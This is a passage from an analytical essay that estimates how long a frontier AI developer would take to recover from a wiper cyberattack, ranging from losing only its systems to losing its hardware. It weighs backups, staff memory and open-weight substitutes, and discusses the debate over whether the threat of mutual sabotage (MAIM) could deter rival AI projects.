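A planner should stay near the threefold row. MIRI's figure is based on whichever later model reached a given level with the least computing, and a company that is catching up with a leader can often learn from the leader's model. Ho thinks that better data, including text generated by other models, accounts for most of the measured progress. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing. A developer that has lost its models has also lost the best ones for training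 new models this way, although any synthetic text they generated before the attack will still help if it was in the backups.

Gains over a competitor can be much larger. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. But a frontier developer needs to know how much it has improved on its own methods from eight months ago, which were presumably already good.

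### Five degrees of loss

The ranges below use the formula with 10 to 30 days for rebuilding. They also include 30 to 90 days for post-training, tests and failed starts when the developer has to train a model from scratch.

| What the attack destroys | Days needed | Setback | Driving assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems only; checkpoints safe | 10–30 to rebuild, 1 to repeat | 11 to 31 days | How soon investigators are sure that the intruder has gone |
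| The last weeks of a run | 10–30 to rebuild, 14–60 to repeat | 24 to 90 days | When the intruder first reached the cluster |
| All weights and training state; data and code safe | 10–30 to rebuild, 23–113 to retrain, 30–90 for the rest | 63 to 233 days | How long the original run took, and how much faster the developer can repeat it |
| Data and code too | 10–30 to rebuild, 90–270 to rewrite code and replace data, 45–225 to retrain, 30–90 for the rest | 175 to 615 days | How much the staff remember, and whether they still have AI tools |
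| Hardware as well | 210–390 to replace it, 45–225 to retrain, 30–90 for the rest | 285 to 705 days | Delivery times for chips and electrical equipment |

Each range runs from the sum of the best values for every part to the sum of the worst. The parts are unlikely to all go equally well or badly, so the most likely figure lies well inside the range.

A developer that loses only its systems would have to repeat a single day of training, assuming it saves a daily copy to a write-once store. Almost all the delay would come from rebuilding the systems, so faster processors would hardly shorten it.

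The developer would lose the last weeks of a training run, back to its latest clean copy, which could range from two weeks old to older than a 60-day intrusion. It would repeat the lost days at the old speed, because it has the same cluster as before and can't easily change its methods in the middle of a run.

A very old clean checkpoint may be of little use, because starting again with newer methods may be faster. Suppose an attack hits on day 70 of a 100-day run and engineers trust only the checkpoint from day 10. Continuing from it takes 90 days. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the developer's current methods are about 1.23 times as efficient as those it chose 70 days earlier, and a new run takes 81 days. The nine days saved would disappear if the new methods failed at full scale, so neither option is clearly better.

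**All weights and training state.** The low figure is for repeating the 90-day run on a cluster that has doubled in size, and the high figure is for a 225-day run on a cluster that hasn't grown. With 20 days for rebuilding, 45 for retraining on the doubled cluster and 60 for the rest, the setback is 125 days, or about four months.

If the developer also loses its data and code, retraining takes twice as long as it would with them. The efficiency gain drops out of the formula because the better methods and data behind it are lost.

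The developer has also lost the results of its experiments, which cost far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

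At OpenAI's ratio, the other work behind a 90-day training run would occupy the same cluster for more than 800 days. The developer would not repeat all of it, because its staff know which ideas worked. Repeating a tenth would take about 80 days and could overlap with rewriting the code. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio describes a year's spending rather than the history of one model.

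Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. A developer that has lost its records but kept its researchers should be able to skip more experiments than either company, because its researchers already know its training recipe.

If the attack also destroys hardware, replacing the cluster's processors could take seven to thirteen months. Staff can rewrite code and collect data during the wait, so the 90 to 270 days needed for that work don't add to the total. The seven-to-thirteen-month estimate assumes that the developer can't rent a comparable cluster elsewhere. If it can, the setback would be closer to that of the previous case.

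### What could shorten the delay

A model that customers use is likely to survive because copies of it run in many data centres. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both use other companies' computers, and that Anthropic is at least spreading its work across cloud providers. One surviving copy would save the developer from retraining that model, and engineers could use it at once to write code or generate training text. But the copy would lack the optimizer state and wouldn't help with a newer model still in training.

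#### What the staff remember

What researchers remember survives a wipe. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most important ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A researcher who remembers such an idea could also dictate it to a colleague on the recovery team.

Other know-how is too bulky to remember. RAND's example is a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Ten engineers who each finished 100 tested lines a day would need 50 working days to rewrite 50,000 lines. They would write some of it better the second time, but they would probably forget many small settings and fixes, and discover each omission only when a run went wrong.

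The developer should interview its researchers in the first week after an attack, while they have little else to do and their memories are fresh. Two researchers who worked on the same project will probably recall more if they are interviewed together.

#### Starting from someone else's model

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the leading closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A developer that had lost everything could install one on rented servers, adapt it with its own post-training and offer it to customers within weeks. The developer could also train the model further, or train a new model on its outputs.

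The average may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results probably better indicate how well the substitute would work for customers.

Open models also limit how long a lost capability can stay out of reach. If they keep trailing the frontier by four to ten months, one of them will match a destroyed model within ten months of that model's release, even if the developer does nothing. This limit would matter most after a loss of both data and code, when rebuilding alone could take twenty months. It depends on other companies continuing to publish their weights, and it wouldn't restore the developer's lead.

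### What could lengthen it

Losing its own models would slow a developer's engineers as well as its customers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites staff at frontier labs who said in February 2025 that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code and who expected that share to reach three-quarters by the end of the year. A more recent sign comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

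The wide range for rewriting code and replacing data comes mainly from this dependence on AI tools. If the work takes 90 days with tools that triple an engineer's output, it takes 270 without them. The high figure is pessimistic, because engineers could use an open-weight model or pay for a competitor's. However, the developer would be reluctant to send secret code to a competitor, and open models are weaker at some of the tasks that matter most here. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts their lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which would hamper a team searching millions of files for an intruder's traces. The developer should keep an offline copy of its best coding model, with everything needed to run it on a few servers.

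A recovery that keeps the same few specialists working nights for a month will also tire them. They will make mistakes, and some may leave afterwards for a company with a working cluster. When the files are gone, the only remaining record of the research is what the staff remember, and part of it is lost with each resignation. The developer would be wise to offer retention payments early and rotate the specialists, even if this adds a few days to the recovery.

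#### Repeated attacks

An attacker who has succeeded once may try again. Suppose each wipe stops work for 20 days, and the attacker gets back in after every 60 days of normal work. If the checkpoints survive each time, the developer trains for 60 of every 80 days, or three-quarters of its usual pace. If each wipe also destroys every checkpoint, a 90-day run never finishes. Checkpoint copies that the attacker can't reach are therefore far more valuable against repeated attacks than against a single one. The risk of repeated attacks also justifies taking an extra week to remove the intruder.

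### Published views on sabotage and delay

Few writers have estimated the delay. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart (2025) asked how long the leading American developer would take to become competitive again after sabotage. Thiergart was considering the moment when AI systems start to do most AI research, and warned that a developer sabotaged then might have lost permanently. The talk's often-quoted "days, weeks, months" refers to how long the victim might have to recover and still compete, which Thiergart said nobody knows. The ranges above estimate how long the recovery itself would take, and if the deadline were days, even a developer with perfect checkpoints would miss it.

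Harris and Harris visited a $2 billion data centre with former special forces operators and asked its head of security how long repairs would take after a strike on one key component. The head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris add that many critical parts have waiting lists of several years, though special government powers could shorten the wait considerably. The estimate comes from one person and covers one site, and heavy redactions make it hard to check. It agrees fairly well with the seven to thirteen months for replacing processors, but it applies only to physical damage. A wiper that didn't damage the transformers or cooling wouldn't cause this kind of delay.

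#### The argument about mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between AI powers. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state would know this, none would try. The paper's ladder of escalation runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes, which it considers probably unnecessary. It places "deleting code" on the same rung as open cyberattacks on data centres.

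The threat of sabotage can deter an AI project only if the sabotage would set the project back enough to make it pointless. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would, because owners can rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere, and cyberattacks alone may not stop a project. They also question whether a state would carry out the threat, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

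MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that sabotage would delay a project without preventing it, because developers watch their models' performance closely during training and would probably notice interference and go back to the last good version. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. The essay acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and the players may not have known how hard recovery is.

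MIRI's objection is persuasive when the last good version survives. The delay is then one to three months by the estimates above, which would hardly deter a state that expected to dominate the world. If the attack reaches every copy and the data and code are lost too, the delay could exceed a year. Whether sabotage can deter anyone therefore depends partly on the targets' backups. Good offline copies weaken the threat that MAIM relies on and give a rival less reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable and advise against fortifying data centres, so they might not welcome such backups, but a company has little reason to leave its own work exposed.

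#### A model of physical strikes

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much physical strikes on computing capacity would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It forecasts each country's computing capacity and assumes that research advances faster when researchers have more of it. It then removes part of that capacity, in some versions along with chip factories, and calculates how much later the country reaches a chosen level of AI.

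Overall, the modelled delay is roughly one to five years. Even destroying 90 percent of a country's AI chips once has little effect if the chip factories survive, because each year adds more computing capacity than the year before. Stopping chip production delays progress much more. The model assumes that the country keeps paying for new data centres despite the attacks. In some versions of the model, the government also gives 90 percent of the surviving chips to the leading project, which cancels much of the delay.

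These figures don't carry over to a wiper attack on one company. The strikes destroy chips but leave every weight file, dataset and researcher's notebook intact, while a wiper erases the data and leaves the chips. Most of the longer delays come from closing factories, which a wiper doesn't affect. The model also covers a whole country, whose leading project can take over other companies' chips. A single company that loses its AI models can't take over its competitors' models, and those competitors will keep working while it recovers. The model measures the time to a future level of AI, whereas a developer hit by a wiper first has to get back to where it was.

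One part of the reasoning does apply, namely that rapid growth in computing makes past losses easier to replace. The formula represents this effect with c.

### How the delay compares with the gaps between developers

The leading developers are so close that even a short delay could change their order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that in March 2026 Anthropic ranked first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would have preferred Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53 percent of the time.

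Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to about eight points, so the two-point gap between these models corresponds to roughly a month.

Leads are also short. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for about a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months.

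A developer that lost only its systems would recover in 11 to 31 days. It could easily lose first place in that time but would still be among the leaders. Losing the last weeks of a training run could set it back by up to three months, about as long as o1 stayed ahead of competing models. By then competitors might have released two better models, and some customers would have left.

The middle estimate is that losing all the weights would set the developer back by about four months, the average lag between the leading models and the best open-weight ones. The high estimate, nearly eight months, is slightly more than the average gap between American and Chinese models, which Epoch AI puts at seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. A company that also lost its data and code could fall further behind than Chinese developers have been at any point since 2023, and might find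 it cheaper to merge with a competitor than to catch up.

These comparisons use released models. A company with a much stronger model that it uses only internally would start further ahead than the index suggests, but it might also lose more, because such a model exists in fewer places.

They also assume that AI keeps improving at its present pace. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems do the research themselves and progress is ten times as fast. If its competitors kept working, a developer with a 30-day outage would then fall as far behind as it would in 300 days at the present pace. A commenter defending the MAIM paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article similarly warns that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability. AI engineers might also speed up parts of the recovery, such as rewriting code, but they could do much less about the wait for replacement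 hardware or the hours it takes to read a tape.
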